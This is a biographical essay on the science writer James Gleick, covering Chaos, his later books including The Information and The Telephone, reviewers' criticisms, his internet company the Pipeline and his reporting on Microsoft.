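# James Gleick: science reporter, internet founder and historian of information

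## Newspaper work and the making of Chaos

James Gleick, born in New York City in 1954, is an American journalist and historian who writes about science and technology for general readers. His first book, *Chaos* (1987), made the "butterfly effect" a household phrase, and *The Information* (2011) is a history of how people have stored, sent and measured knowledge. He has also run an internet company and led the main professional organisation of American book authors, and he now reviews books about chatbots, among other things, for The New York Review of Books. The main dates:

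- 1976: graduates from Harvard, then helps found the Minneapolis weekly *Metropolis*
- 1979: joins The New York Times, where he works for ten years
- 1987: *Chaos*
- 1992: *Genius*, a life of the physicist Richard Feynman
- 1993–95: founds and runs The Pipeline, an early internet service
- 1995–99: writes the "Fast Forward" column in The New York Times Magazine
- 1999: *Faster*
- 2002: *What Just Happened*, collected journalism
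- 2003: *Isaac Newton*
- 2011: *The Information*
- 2016: *Time Travel*
- 2017–19: president of the Authors Guild
- 2026: *The Telephone*

### From the Crimson to the Times

Gleick studied English and linguistics, not science, and wrote for the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson (Boles, 2026, *Hello?*). He seems to have given most of his attention to the newspaper. "I wasn't thinking about science then, I just liked journalism," he told Publishers Weekly in 2002.

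*Metropolis* was an alternative weekly and, by most accounts, a good one. Smith (2024), in *Portrait of MUGGER As a Young MUGGER*, remembers a well-funded start-up with decent wages and meticulous design. It went bust in 18 months, and Smith, who co-owned a weekly in Baltimore, blames the founders' belief that smart stories alone would attract readers and advertisers. Steinlicht (2014), in *the ends*, thought *Metropolis* did everything better than its local rival, which outlived it.

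Gleick returned to New York and joined the Times in 1979 as an editor on the metropolitan desk. Accounts differ on how much of the next decade he spent on science. On his website he mentions only ten years as an editor and reporter, while Publishers Weekly credits him with two years as the paper's official science reporter. The two years probably cover only that post, since he had already begun writing about science for the Sunday magazine. He explained in the same interview that a "kid on the metro desk" could not offer the magazine a long piece on Middle Eastern politics, because the paper had plenty of people who knew about that. He could offer a piece on something called chaos theory, and the editors agreed.

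### Two profiles and a book

His magazine subjects included the biologist Stephen Jay Gould and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, but the two who led to the book were Mitchell Feigenbaum and Benoit Mandelbrot. Feigenbaum had trained as a particle physicist and in the mid-1970s, at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, found a hidden order in the way many different systems become disordered. According to Wolfram's *Mitchell Feigenbaum (1944–2019), 4.66920160910299067185320382…* (2019), he published very little. Mandelbrot, a mathematician at IBM, coined the word "fractal" for shapes that, according to IBM's *Benoît Mandelbrot*, contain smaller and smaller copies of a pattern nested inside one another.

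*Chaos* grew out of two magazine articles. Gleick told Publishers Weekly that he wrote it fast because he had limited leave from the Times and a small advance from Dan Frank, his editor at Viking.

*Chaos* keeps the style of a magazine profile. It opens with Feigenbaum at Los Alamos, and Horgan, in *Mitchell Feigenbaum and the End of Chaoplexity*, calls him perhaps the book's most compelling character. Gleick then presents each discovery as a scene. The first chapter begins, "The sun beat down through a sky that had never seen clouds," and the reader learns only in the fifth sentence that this is weather inside a computer. The chapter synopsis on the Mathematical Association of America's *Chaos* page also covers pendulum clocks, playground swings, Jupiter's Great Red Spot and wildlife populations.

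Gleick connects these with an argument about the sociology of science. People in unconnected fields had noticed similar oddities that their colleagues ignored, and in the 1970s they discovered one another. Gleick argued that a new science had formed at the margins of several old ones.

### The idea, in weather and in arithmetic

Chaos in the mathematical sense is behaviour that follows exact rules yet cannot be predicted far ahead, because tiny differences at the start grow quickly. Edward Lorenz, a meteorologist at MIT, came across it by accident. He had programmed an early computer with a dozen equations that crudely imitated the atmosphere. One day he took a shortcut by copying the numbers from the middle of an old printout and typing them in as the start of a new run. An hour later the machine had simulated about two months, and the new weather had diverged from the old. The cause was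 rounding, because the computer held six decimal places in memory but printed only three. The number .506127 had become .506, a change of about one part in four thousand. Gleick dates this run to 1961, while Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Chaos* (1994) dates it to the winter of 1960.

Lorenz had stumbled on behaviour that seems random but follows precise and often easily expressed rules, as he describes it in *The Essence of Chaos* (2005). The mechanism is usually called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. In Gleick's popular version, from a piece in Education Week (1989), a butterfly stirs the air in Beijing and transforms storm systems in New York a month later.

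One line of arithmetic reproduces the effect. The formula 4x(1 − x) turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new x, which then goes back into the formula. Starting from 0.3, the first step gives 4 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84 and the second gives 4 × 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.5376. A second run repeats the process from 0.3001.

| Step | Starting from 0.3 | Starting from 0.3001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5372 |
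| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.3143 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0096 |
| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 |
| 13 | 0.9883 | 0.5002 |
| 14 | 0.0464 | 1.0000 |

For four steps the two runs agree to within a thousandth. By the fourteenth, one is near the bottom of the range and the other is almost at the top, although the rule contains no randomness. Each step multiplies a small gap by roughly the size of 4 − 8x. That factor is close to zero when x is near one half and close to 4 when x is near either end, and over a long run the gap doubles per step on average. A forecaster who measures the starting value a thousand times more accurately therefore gains only about ten more steps, since ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024.

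Feigenbaum's discovery concerns how this behaviour begins. Replacing the 4 with an adjustable number r turns the formula into a crude model of an animal population from one year to the next. When r is a little below 3, the population settles on a single value. Above 3 it alternates between two values. It cycles through four above about 3.4495, eight above 3.5441 and sixteen above 3.5644, and the doublings keep getting closer together until chaos begins near 3.57. The distances between these thresholds are about 0.4495, 0.0946 and 0.0203. The first divided by the second is 4.75, and the second divided by the third is 4.66. With further doublings, the ratio approaches 4.669…, known as Feigenbaum's constant, which measures how quickly the gaps between doublings shrink as r nears the onset of chaos.

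Surprisingly, the same number turns up for a class of formulas whose graphs have a single smooth hump, whatever the formulas describe. Wolfram writes that Feigenbaum held his professorship at Rockefeller University for more than thirty years essentially because of this discovery.

### A bestseller

*Chaos* was a finalist for both the National Book Award and the Pulitzer Prize. Publishers Weekly reported in 1988 that Penguin's paperback had a first printing of 100,000. English-language sales eventually passed a million, according to the Dutch mathematician Ferdinand Verhulst in *Hype! An Exchange of Views* (Verhulst, Krantz and Koblitz, 2014).

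Many reviewers accepted the book's big claim as well as its stories. Osman's *Patterns of order in disorder* (1989), in The Spectator, suggested that a science as important as Newton's and Darwin's might be beginning. *The fascinating physics of everyday complexity, beautifully portrayed*, by the physicists Glazier and Gunaratne in Physics Today, told much the same history as Gleick had, of scattered researchers whom the mainstream ignored until they recognised a common pursuit. A Los Angeles Times reviewer (1989) called the book masterful but asked "what do they show?" about the computer pictures that had come to stand for the subject.

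It also influenced Tom Stoppard's play *Arcadia* and Michael Crichton's novel *Jurassic Park*, in which the mathematician Ian Malcolm studies the unpredictability of an island of regenerated dinosaurs. Gleick was part of the inspiration for Malcolm. "Butterfly effect" and "strange attractor" entered ordinary speech, though, as Kamminga observed in *What is this thing called chaos*, people did not always use them precisely.

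### What the mathematicians objected to

The sharpest criticism came from mathematicians. John Franks reviewed the book in The Mathematical Intelligencer in 1989. Kamminga quotes his judgment of the field, that even professional scientists find it hard to tell excessive hype from solid achievement and that "Chaos has given us both." According to Eglash, Franks also gave the digital computer much of the credit for chaos theory. Eglash disputes this, arguing that many of the early discoveries came from analog systems. The argument in the journal continued for two more issues that year, with contributions from Gleick, Mandelbrot and the mathematicians Morris Hirsch and Steven Krantz.

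In his complaint about method, Hirsch wrote that many important chaotic systems, including the earliest and most influential, were discovered through mathematical proof, without simulation or physical experiment. Gleick replied that this view treated "mathematics strictly as a hermetic enterprise".

Much of the history supports Hirsch. *Blindspots of empiricism in the discovery of chaos theory* (Park, 2026) describes how the topologist Stephen Smale did some of the decisive work of the 1960s with hardly any computing. Smale came across a tangle of orbits that Henri Poincaré had described in 1890 and reduced it to a simple operation, the "horseshoe", which stretches a square and folds it back on itself. He then proved that the result was chaotic. But Lorenz did find chaos on a computer, and Verhulst dates the excitement in the applied sciences from computations like his. Gleick covered both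 Smale and Lorenz, and his second chapter includes the horseshoe. He also reported the mathematician Heinz-Otto Peitgen's view that one could suspend the demand for proof for a while, explore on a screen, and return to rigour later. A pure mathematician may dislike those priorities, but the disagreement is about emphasis.

Gleick wrote that Poincaré, Maxwell and even Einstein had seen pieces of the puzzle long before, and that others had then forgotten them. "Forgotten" is about right for physics but too strong for mathematics as a whole. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico (2002) say in *Writing the History of Dynamical Systems and Chaos* that mathematicians, at least, never forgot Poincaré. Yet Smale recalled that nobody at the conferences he attended in the late 1950s seemed aware of this part of Poincaré's work, and that he found it himself while browsing in another mathematician's collected papers.

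The physicist Freeman Dyson praised the book but pointed out that Gleick had left out Mary Cartwright and J. E. Littlewood, two British mathematicians who found in the 1940s that an equation from radio engineering could behave in very complicated ways. Their work led fairly directly to the horseshoe. *Pioneer Women in Chaos Theory* (2009) tells how Smale published a conjecture that amounted to "chaos doesn't exist", received a letter from the mathematician Norman Levinson pointing out the mistake, and worked out the horseshoe by turning the results of Cartwright, Littlewood and Levinson into geometry. A history of how the science came together should have included them, and this factual omission is more serious than any question of who gets the better scenes.

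Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico quote Gleick as ranking chaos with relativity and quantum mechanics as the century's third great revolution in physics, and call such assessments overblown. In the prologue, Gleick attributes the ranking to the field's most passionate advocates, so he was reporting enthusiasm as well as sharing it. His next claim, that chaos cuts away at the tenets of Newton's physics as the other two revolutions did, is weaker. Relativity and quantum mechanics contradict Newton's laws, but chaos, as Park points out, contradicts none of the fundamental principles of classical physics. It overturned what physicists assumed about how classical systems usually behave. Gleick's claim is wrong if "tenets" means the laws, but it holds if the word means the old confidence that known laws make the future calculable, and the physicist he quotes next speaks only of predictability.

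People who know the mathematics well still disagree about whether a change of that kind should be called a "revolution". Verhulst thinks it should, and he found no serious mathematical mistakes in the book. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico describe it as a convergence in the 1970s, when a body of mathematics, a set of disorderly natural phenomena and the computer came together and reshaped one another. Their account is fairly close to Gleick's own picture of a science assembled from unlikely sources.

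Krantz was still unpersuaded in 2014. He thought that anyone who can integrate could work out the basic idea of chaos unaided, that Lorenz gets credit that belongs to Poincaré and others, and that Mandelbrot "did not invent much of anything". He added that a butterfly in Brazil obviously cannot cause a tsunami even a hundred feet away. That is true, but Gleick's butterfly supplies no energy to the storm and only changes which weather arrives a month later, much as the fourth decimal place does in the table above. Krantz conceded that mathematicians could be grateful for the publicity, and that chaos and fractals had done them no particular harm.

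## The books from Genius to The Telephone

After *Chaos*, which covers dozens of scientists, Gleick wrote *Genius* (1992), a biography of the physicist Richard Feynman. It follows Feynman from his childhood in Far Rockaway, New York, through MIT, Princeton and the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos to Cornell and Caltech. Feynman shared the 1965 Nobel Prize for his work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Gleick thought at least three of Feynman's later achievements might have earned him another, including a theory of why very cold liquid helium flows without friction.

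Feynman had already told much of this story in two popular books of anecdotes, which Gleick considered "mostly accurate, but strongly filtered" and tried not to rely on. While researching the book, Gleick found a letter that Feynman wrote to his first wife, Arline, sixteen months after her death. Freeman Dyson, a friend and Cornell colleague of Feynman's who appears in the book, wrote in Physics Today that reading it made him feel he knew Feynman better. The physicist Philip Anderson praised Gleick in Science for getting past the "joker and self-created legend". The complaints were about the physics. Walter Moore in The New York Times regretted the lack of equations, and Alan Lightman, who admired the portrait of the scientific community, wanted clearer explanations of what Feynman had done. *Genius* was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize and the National Book Award.

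*Faster* (1999) is a set of short chapters about hurry. Gleick visits the military office that keeps America's atomic clocks, considers the door-close button in elevators, and asks why people with so many time-saving devices feel they have less time. He describes a "multitasking, channel-flipping, fast-forwarding citizenry". Twelve years later, David Shenk used the phrase when he wondered who would finish Gleick's much longer book on information (Shenk, 2011, *The Selfish Bit*).

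*Isaac Newton* (2003), Gleick's third Pulitzer finalist, is a short life of a solitary man who spent years on alchemy and theology as well as mathematics and physics. The novelist John Banville was too generous when he wrote in The Guardian that it would "surely stand as the definitive study for a very long time to come". Richard Westfall's 1980 biography runs to some nine hundred pages and goes much further into the science, though Gleick's may well be the better place to start.

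### The Information: drums, dictionaries and telegraphs

*The Information* came out in March 2011. In it, Gleick claims that information is "the blood and the fuel, the vital principle" of the world. The book follows the order of its subtitle, *A History, a Theory, a Flood*. It covers the thousands of years in which people exchanged information without measuring it, then the theory that let them measure it, then the present glut.

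Gleick begins with the talking drums of central Africa. An English missionary, John Carrington, arrived in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1938, learned the drum language of the Kele speakers and published a study of it in 1949. Every syllable in Kele has either a high or a low tone. The drummer reproduces the tones but not the vowels or consonants.

A two-syllable word has only four possible tone patterns, so many words sound identical on the drum. Because each beat has two possible tones, picking one word out of a thousand takes at least ten beats (2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns). Drummers therefore replaced short words with long stock phrases, such as "the moon looks down at the earth" for "moon". The extra words are redundancy, the part of a message that the receiver could have predicted from the rest. With them, a listener who misses a beat can still recognise the phrase.

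Freeman Dyson's 2011 review in The New York Review of Books includes an example from 1954, when Carrington's wife called him home for lunch. Her drum message began and ended with "come come", addressed him as "white man spirit in forest" and told him "Woman with yam awaits". On average, drummers used about eight words for each spoken one. Dyson infers that tones carry about an eighth of the information in spoken Kele. This figure is rough because it assumes that drummers added no more words than they needed.

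The chapters on writing are weaker. Gleick calls the written word a prerequisite for conscious thought "as we understand it". The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, who reviewed the book for The New York Times, recognised this as an argument that the classicist Eric Havelock made in the 1970s and that scholars have largely discredited (Nunberg, 2011, *Book Review*). The computer scientist Ernest Davis knew of no theory of consciousness that comes close to supporting the claim. *The Life of Information* (Davis, 2011) also disputes Gleick's statement that scripture was not truly fixed before print, noting that medieval manuscripts of the Hebrew Bible differ from the modern text only in rare and minor errors.

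Gleick then turns to dictionaries, from Robert Cawdrey's English word list of 1604 to the Oxford English Dictionary. According to Davis, Gleick gives the impression that Cawdrey invented alphabetical order, which Arabic lexicographers had used since the thirteenth century. Davis also thinks the chapter is largely irrelevant, which is a little harsh. Alphabetical order lets a reader find a word by its spelling without knowing its meaning, and the book's central theory also depends on separating symbols from their meaning.

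Gleick devotes a long chapter to the Victorian mathematician Charles Babbage. Babbage designed a Difference Engine to calculate mathematical tables and then an Analytical Engine that could have followed programs, some of which Ada Lovelace wrote, but he finished neither machine. Gleick tells this well, as the story of a man whose true subject, information, did not yet exist as a category. He also repeats Babbage's letter to Tennyson objecting to the arithmetic of "Every minute dies a man, / Every minute one is born."

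Two reviewers thought Gleick gave Babbage too much credit. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota, points out in *Information and Human Society* that a Swedish lawyer, Per Georg Scheutz, modified the Difference Engine's design and had his teenage son build a working prototype for a tiny fraction of what the British government had spent. Gleick leaves them out. Odlyzko thinks the important line of descent runs from the punched cards of the Jacquard loom to the tabulating machines of census bureaus and insurers, and then to IBM. Davis agrees that Gleick greatly exaggerates the Analytical Engine's importance.

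Claude Chappe and Samuel Morse made telegraph messages faster to send by removing redundancy, which the drummers had added for clarity. In 1793 Chappe began building a chain of towers across France, about seven miles apart. Their operators copied one another's signals with large movable arms, at about three signals a minute. Written French uses many more letters than a reader needs, so Chappe compressed it with a code book of eight thousand phrases and names, many of which took only two signals. Morse later gave the most common letters the shortest codes, and customers of the electric telegraph saved money by writing "gmlet" for "give my love to".

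### Shannon's measure

In 1948, Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, the telephone company's research laboratory, brought both practices under one theory. His paper "A Mathematical Theory of Communication" deals with sending a message over a noisy channel so that someone else can recover it. He wrote that whether the message means anything is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". An engineer has to build the line before anyone knows what callers will say, so it must handle any message they might choose. The design therefore depends on how many messages are possible and how likely each one is.

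Shannon's unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a rare outcome carries more than a common one. Averaging over all the outcomes gives the entropy of the source, the average number of bits per symbol that it produces:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For a fair coin, each side has probability ½ and carries 1 bit, so H = ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit per toss. If a coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, heads is expected and carries only 0.152 bits, while tails carries 3.322 bits. The average is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits per toss.

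The figure sets a limit on compression. Anyone can record the biased coin with one binary digit per toss, but a code that takes the tosses in pairs does better:

| Pair of tosses | Probability | Code |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.81 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 10 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 110 |
| tails, tails | 0.01 | 111 |

The average length is 0.81 × 1 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.09 × 3 + 0.01 × 3 = 1.29 digits per pair, or about 0.65 per toss. Codes for longer blocks can come as close to 0.47 as one likes, but no code that preserves every toss can average less. The plain record is therefore about 53 per cent redundant. English is also highly redundant, and Shannon estimated how much by having people guess a text letter by letter.

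Redundancy can reduce errors on a noisy channel. If a channel flips one digit in ten, a sender can transmit every digit three times and the receiver can take the majority. An error then requires at least two flips out of three, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time, but the message is three times as long. Shannon proved that much better codes exist, and that below a certain rate, called the capacity of the channel, errors can become as rare as the sender wishes.

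Davis called Gleick's hundred pages on Shannon the most complete biography of him yet written. Odlyzko wished Gleick had covered the three coding methods, all from recent decades, that come close to Shannon's limit. Davis found it strange that Gleick explains how Babbage's engine, the telephone switchboard and the quantum computer work, but not how an ordinary electronic computer does.

Gleick also ranks Shannon's theory above the transistor, which Bell Labs announced in the same year. Davis finds this "patently absurd" and remarks that most American computer science students never encounter the theory. The ranking is less absurd for communications, where the advances that followed Shannon's paper made smartphones possible and let engineers control spacecraft near Saturn. But smartphones also need transistors, and Odlyzko, who gives these examples, suspects that someone else would soon have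 had similar insights to Shannon's.

### Genes, memes and the flood

Gleick moves from Shannon to biology, writing that "genes themselves are made of bits." In the 1950s Francis Crick, who had discovered the structure of DNA with James Watson, still put "information" in quotation marks when he wrote about cells. Biologists soon dropped the quotation marks. DNA has four chemical letters, so each position can hold up to 2 bits, and the roughly three billion positions in a human genome can hold up to about six billion bits.

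Gleick extends the idea to memes, the biologist Richard Dawkins's name for tunes, fads and beliefs that spread from mind to mind by copying. Dawkins had described bodies as the temporary vehicles of genes. Gleick similarly treats people as hosts of an "infosphere" that they cannot own, and he quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's joke that "A scholar is just a library's way of making another library." He also writes sympathetically about the physicist John Wheeler's conjecture that physics itself rests on information, which Wheeler summed up as "It from Bit".

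Shenk was impressed by the writing but objected to Gleick's statement that no outside event can change the genetic message, because signals from the environment affect how a cell uses its genes. Gleick is right that such signals generally do not change the sequence. But the same sequence can have different results in different environments, so no one can tell what a body will be like by counting the sequence's bits.

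The last chapters are about having too much information. In 1949 Shannon guessed that the Library of Congress, the largest store on his list, held a hundred trillion bits, or 12.5 terabytes. By 2011, as Dyson noted, a disk drive of that capacity cost about a thousand dollars. Gleick knows that the complaint of overload is older than the technology. Ball (2011), in *The Information*, cites the scholar Robert Burton, who felt himself drowning in books and pamphlets in 1621. Gleick's remedies are filtering and searching. Davis particularly enjoyed his long account of Wikipedia, but considered overload a minor issue next to the loss of privacy and the damage to journalism.

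### One word for many things

The main criticism of *The Information* is that it uses the word "information" too broadly. Bits measure how far a signal narrows the possibilities. People who worry about access to information, or feel overwhelmed by it, mean something they can understand and use. Nunberg argues that Gleick slips from one sense to the other when he measures the modern flood of information in bytes, since the text of *War and Peace* takes up less disk space than a Madonna video. The two senses differ even more under Shannon's formula, which gives a page of random letters more entropy than a page of Tolstoy because nobody can predict any of the letters.

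Odlyzko also disagrees with the book about causes. Gleick presents information as an independent force, while Odlyzko would rather treat it as something people produce and use for their own purposes. One of his examples is the British Penny Post of 1840, which Gleick does not mention. It hugely increased ordinary correspondence through a low uniform price, without any new machine. Other reviewers also wanted more about society. Complete Review's *The Information* collects extracts from reviews by Ian Pindar, who finds the "flood" chapters lacking in political awareness, and the historian Anthony Grafton, who calls Gleick "a technological determinist, in a moderate way".

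Gleick anticipated part of this. He reports Shannon's warnings to researchers in other fields who had adopted the theory too eagerly. In an epilogue, "The Return of Meaning", he calls what Shannon did a "ruthless sacrifice of meaning" and argues that any account of knowledge has to put the meaning back. He ends with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Library of Babel, where people search through every possible book for lines that make sense. The legal scholar Tim Wu, whose review Gleick quotes on his own page for *The Information*, thinks Gleick deliberately withheld a final definition and left the synthesis to the reader.

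That answer concedes Nunberg's distinction but doesn't remove the difficulty. Drumbeats, coin tosses and DNA letters all offer a definite set of alternatives, so one measure works for all of them. But that measure doesn't support a sentence like "history is the story of information becoming aware of itself", which Odlyzko calls "merely silly", because a number of bits is a quantity and nothing in Shannon's theory suggests that a quantity could be aware of anything.

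Nearly all these critics recommended the book anyway, and Davis called it brilliant. In 2012 it won the Royal Society Winton Prize for Science Books, the PEN/E. O. Wilson Literary Science Writing Award and the Hessell-Tiltman Prize for history.

### Time Travel

*Time Travel* (2016) traces the history of the idea from H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* (1895) through fiction, film, philosophy and physics. Gleick doubts that anyone will ever travel through time. He thinks the past cannot change and the future is open: "The future hasn't been written yet. When did that become controversial?" He is interested in why people want to believe otherwise, and he told National Geographic that every time-travel story is in one way or another about death.

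In The New York Times, the novelist Anthony Doerr enjoyed the mixture. Nicola Davis, in The Guardian, found parts of the book repetitive and grew tired of hearing the plots of obscure stories. Will Mann of International Policy Digest thought the argument about science and art faded in the final third, where the chapter on the nature of time reads more like a philosophical dissertation.

### The Telephone

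According to a *Wired* interview of November 1994, Gleick was studying the telephone for his next book. His next book was *Faster* instead, and some of the research probably went into *The Information*, which describes switchboards in detail. His latest book, *The Telephone*, appeared on 10 November 2026, thirty-two years after the interview.

The book is about something so common that people stopped noticing it. Gleick opens with a film that AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, made for schools in 1965, in which a boy teaches a little girl how to answer a call. In an extract published by Literary Hub, *How the Telephone Changed the World* (2026), he writes that "the paradox of the telephone was its plainness". People briefly noticed it again in February 1975, when a fire in a switching centre in lower Manhattan disrupted service for 175,000 New Yorkers. Repairs took 23 days. Florists,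 delis and funeral parlours had to find other ways to take orders and make appointments, and, as Boles puts it, lovers had to knock on each other's doors.

Gleick deliberately gives the story no hero. Several tinkerers built devices that transmitted sound before Alexander Graham Bell's 1876 patent, including the German Philipp Reis, who made his "Telephon" in 1861. According to Boles's account of the book, Bell's lawyers won him the patent through ethically questionable conduct, and Bell did not entirely understand what he had patented. In its advertising, the publisher, Macmillan, describes a contest of "bribery, fraud, and speculation".

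Historians have long argued about this. The journalist Seth Shulman accused Bell himself of copying from a rival, Elisha Gray. Publishers Weekly's *The Telephone Gambit* relates that Shulman found a twelve-day gap in Bell's laboratory notebook, followed by a note of a return from Washington on 7 March 1876 and a sudden change of approach, three days before the famous call to Watson. Bell's transmitter, like Gray's, used a liquid to vary the current. American Heritage defends Bell by pointing to his 1875 patent for a primitive fax machine, whose drawing already shows liquid transmitters. If so, Bell did not need to get the idea of using a liquid from Gray, although a fax machine does not have to carry a voice. Gleick's case against the lawyers does not depend on whether Bell copied Gray.

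Bell did see that the telephone would connect people socially. By 1880 his company was shipping 5,000 telephones a month, and by 1905 New York City had 200,000 connected homes and businesses. An operator had to join the wires for each call. The first operators were teenage boys, many of whom could not sit still or pay attention, so the companies hired young women, who had few other professions open to them. The job required unfailing politeness and a pleasant voice, and Boles compares the operators to an early Siri. Kirkus Reviews (2026) reports from the book that companies hired Black operators only during the Second World War, and then grudgingly.

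The first reviews of *The Telephone* are warm. In The Week's digest, *Book reviews* (2026), Alexandra Jacobs of The New York Times credits Gleick with restoring the instrument "to its rightful place in history", and Joshua Brustein of Bloomberg is convinced by his argument that "important new technologies arrive unformed" and that their users shape them. Odlyzko had made much the same point in criticizing *The Information*, also using the example of the telephone, which Bell expected to carry music and sermons over long distances but customers used for conversation. Kirkus Reviews admires the new book's fluency and hints at its length, calling it everything a reader ever wanted to know about the telephone, "and then some".

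## The Pipeline, the early web and the Authors Guild

In 1993 home computers connected to other computers over ordinary telephone lines, using modems that turned data into sound and back again. A fast modem carried 14,400 bits a second, about a page of text, so a 100-kilobyte picture took nearly a minute.

The easiest services to dial into were commercial ones such as America Online, CompuServe and Prodigy. They offered mail, news and discussion forums to their own subscribers, but little or no access to the internet, which was larger and harder to get into. Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control* cites the Internet Society's guess that the internet had 1.7 million host computers and 17 million users in August 1993.

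An outsider who managed to get an internet account then had to learn Unix, an operating system controlled by typed commands. To fetch a file, for example, a user typed "ftp" and the address of the computer that held it, logged in, typed more commands to move through its directories, and then typed "get" and the file's exact name. According to a guide from about 1995 on The WELL, a Californian online community, newcomers had needed a "string of Unix commands" only two years before.

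### A customer's session

Gleick founded the Pipeline, an internet service provider, in New York with Uday Ivatury, a programmer from Bombay who had worked on IBM mainframes. They had met at a Manhattan bridge club and were both interested in playing bridge online. The service's selling point was that customers could use the internet without typing commands. Some accounts date the founding to the summer of 1993 and others to December. The earlier date is probably when work began and the later one when the service opened. Early customers paid $15 a month for five hours, $20 for twenty or $35 for unlimited time.

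*Pipeline Help*, which came with the Windows version of the Pipeline, describes a session. The customer chose "Dial!" from a menu and typed a password. The program tried to detect the modem's settings itself, because software that sent people looking for the modem's manual was "our idea of bad software". If the number was busy, the program tried another. A full session lasted until the customer signed off, but a mail-only session lasted just long enough to exchange messages, which helped people who were paying by the hour.

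The call went to a group of Sun Microsystems computers just off Wall Street that connected customers to the internet. When a customer clicked on something, the request went down the telephone line, the Sun computers handled the Unix side, and the result appeared in a window on the customer's screen.

Mail usually came first. Waiting letters arrived in the inbox automatically, which The Pipeline expected to surprise people who had used other services. Customers could write replies offline and queue them for the next call. Internet mail was designed for text, so the software converted an attached picture or program into printable characters, four for every three bytes, and the recipient's copy of the software converted them back. A beginners' guide to addresses explained that people say "at" for the @ sign.

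The main screen showed a list of "pathways". This was Gopher, a University of Minnesota system that arranged the contents of the internet in nested menus. Double-clicking an item opened another list, often on a computer in another country, and after a few lists the customer reached a document, a picture or a live connection to another service. A tool called Veronica searched all the menus by keyword, though the company warned that the results would probably be "an amazing mixture of useful, useless, fascinating, and irrelevant items". Customers could bookmark items they liked.

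The program also gave access to newsgroups, the public discussion boards of a network called Usenet. Customers could choose articles offline and download them the next time they dialed in. The program could display web pages too, though the web was still young and much material was on Gopher.

All of this was already on the internet, but the Pipeline let people use it without first becoming hobbyists. Gleick and Ivatury licensed the software to more than fifteen other providers, including Ireland On-Line and the California Institute of Technology.

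### The sale

Early on 10 February 1995, Gleick told his customers that Performance Systems International, or PSINet, had bought the Pipeline. He did not give the price. PSINet had dial-up lines in many cities, so out-of-town customers would no longer have to pay the Pipeline's steep surcharge. PSINet also planned to build a national service on the Pipeline's software. Gleick said he was "a little behind on a book I was supposed to be writing".

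PSINet soon cut prices with a flat rate for unlimited use, and in April the Pipeline was advertising itself as New York City's largest internet service provider. But PSINet left the consumer business the following year, as the E-Commerce Times later reported, and sold the Pipeline to MindSpring Enterprises. MindSpring dropped the name but let customers keep their pipeline.com addresses.

Gleick seems to have sold the Pipeline at a good moment. Its advantage was its software, but by 1995 anyone could get a point-and-click browser such as Netscape or Mosaic, and Microsoft was promising easy internet access with Windows 95. A small provider with its own program would have had to compete with all of them.

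### Bugs, Microsoft and "Fast Forward"

Gleick had strong views about bad software before he sold software himself. In January 1990 he bought the first version of Microsoft Word for Windows to write a long book, presumably *Genius*. It was full of bugs. His funny account in the New York Times Magazine (1992) describes dashes that changed length and unwanted typefaces that appeared. He reported one bug as a crash, but Microsoft's tester worked out that the computer was pausing for three minutes after each character.

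Looking for help, Gleick found a CompuServe forum where customers and Microsoft's programmers argued around the clock. He was soon spending hours there every week, and he and three other persistent complainers became known as the Winword Gadfly Team. In June 1991 Microsoft flew them to its headquarters to see the next version. They discovered that the programmers kept a list of known bugs called "Won't Fix". One feature, for comparing two versions of a document, did not work at all. A developer privately admitted that it was there mainly to earn a "Yes" in magazine comparison charts, and reviewers gave it one.

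The article also explains why bugs are hard to get rid of. The parts of a program interact, so when a program doubles in size, the opportunities for trouble more than double. Gleick compares this with the number of possible love affairs in an office that grows from 10 people to 20. The number of possible pairs rises from 45 to 190. Programmers therefore had to retest everything after each repair, so even a willing company could issue corrections only a few times a year. Microsoft was not always willing, and one developer reminded Gleick that the licence covered the product "as is" and that the company had no legal duty to worry about lost data.

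Three years later, Gleick wrote about Microsoft's power in "Making Microsoft Safe for Capitalism", the magazine's cover story on 5 November 1995. According to the summary that Young (1995) posted to a mailing list as *800_ape*, Gleick warned that Microsoft might soon be able to charge for every airline ticket, credit card purchase and website visit. He told Publishers Weekly that most people at the time thought the company had succeeded by being "smart and scrappy and innovative". He argued that much of its power came from knowing how to use the "gears and levers" of the computer economy, not from the quality of its products.

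Microsoft's power came mainly from its operating systems. Almost every personal computer ran one, and other companies had to write their programs to work with it. Gleick joined Steve Ballmer, a senior Microsoft executive, on a panel that debated the matter in *Does Microsoft Play Fair?* (Ballmer, Fallows and colleagues, 1996). The debate appeared in Slate, an online magazine that Microsoft itself had just launched.

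Gleick was wrong to forecast that Microsoft would become the toll collector of the web, but his diagnosis of its power was much better. In 1999 a federal judge found that Microsoft had a monopoly in operating systems for personal computers and had used it against competitors, and in 2001 an appeals court upheld much of the case. Gleick thought the judge had the facts right but the courts were too slow. He said that by the time they had dealt with last year's crimes, it was time to apply the lessons to next year's.

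He also wrote about technology in his "Fast Forward" column for the Times magazine. *What Just Happened* (2002) collects his technology journalism of the decade, beginning with the Word article. He left the mistakes in, including his 1995 claim that the internet was not a particularly good medium for pornography. "I'm not embarrassed about the stuff that's out of date", he told Publishers Weekly.

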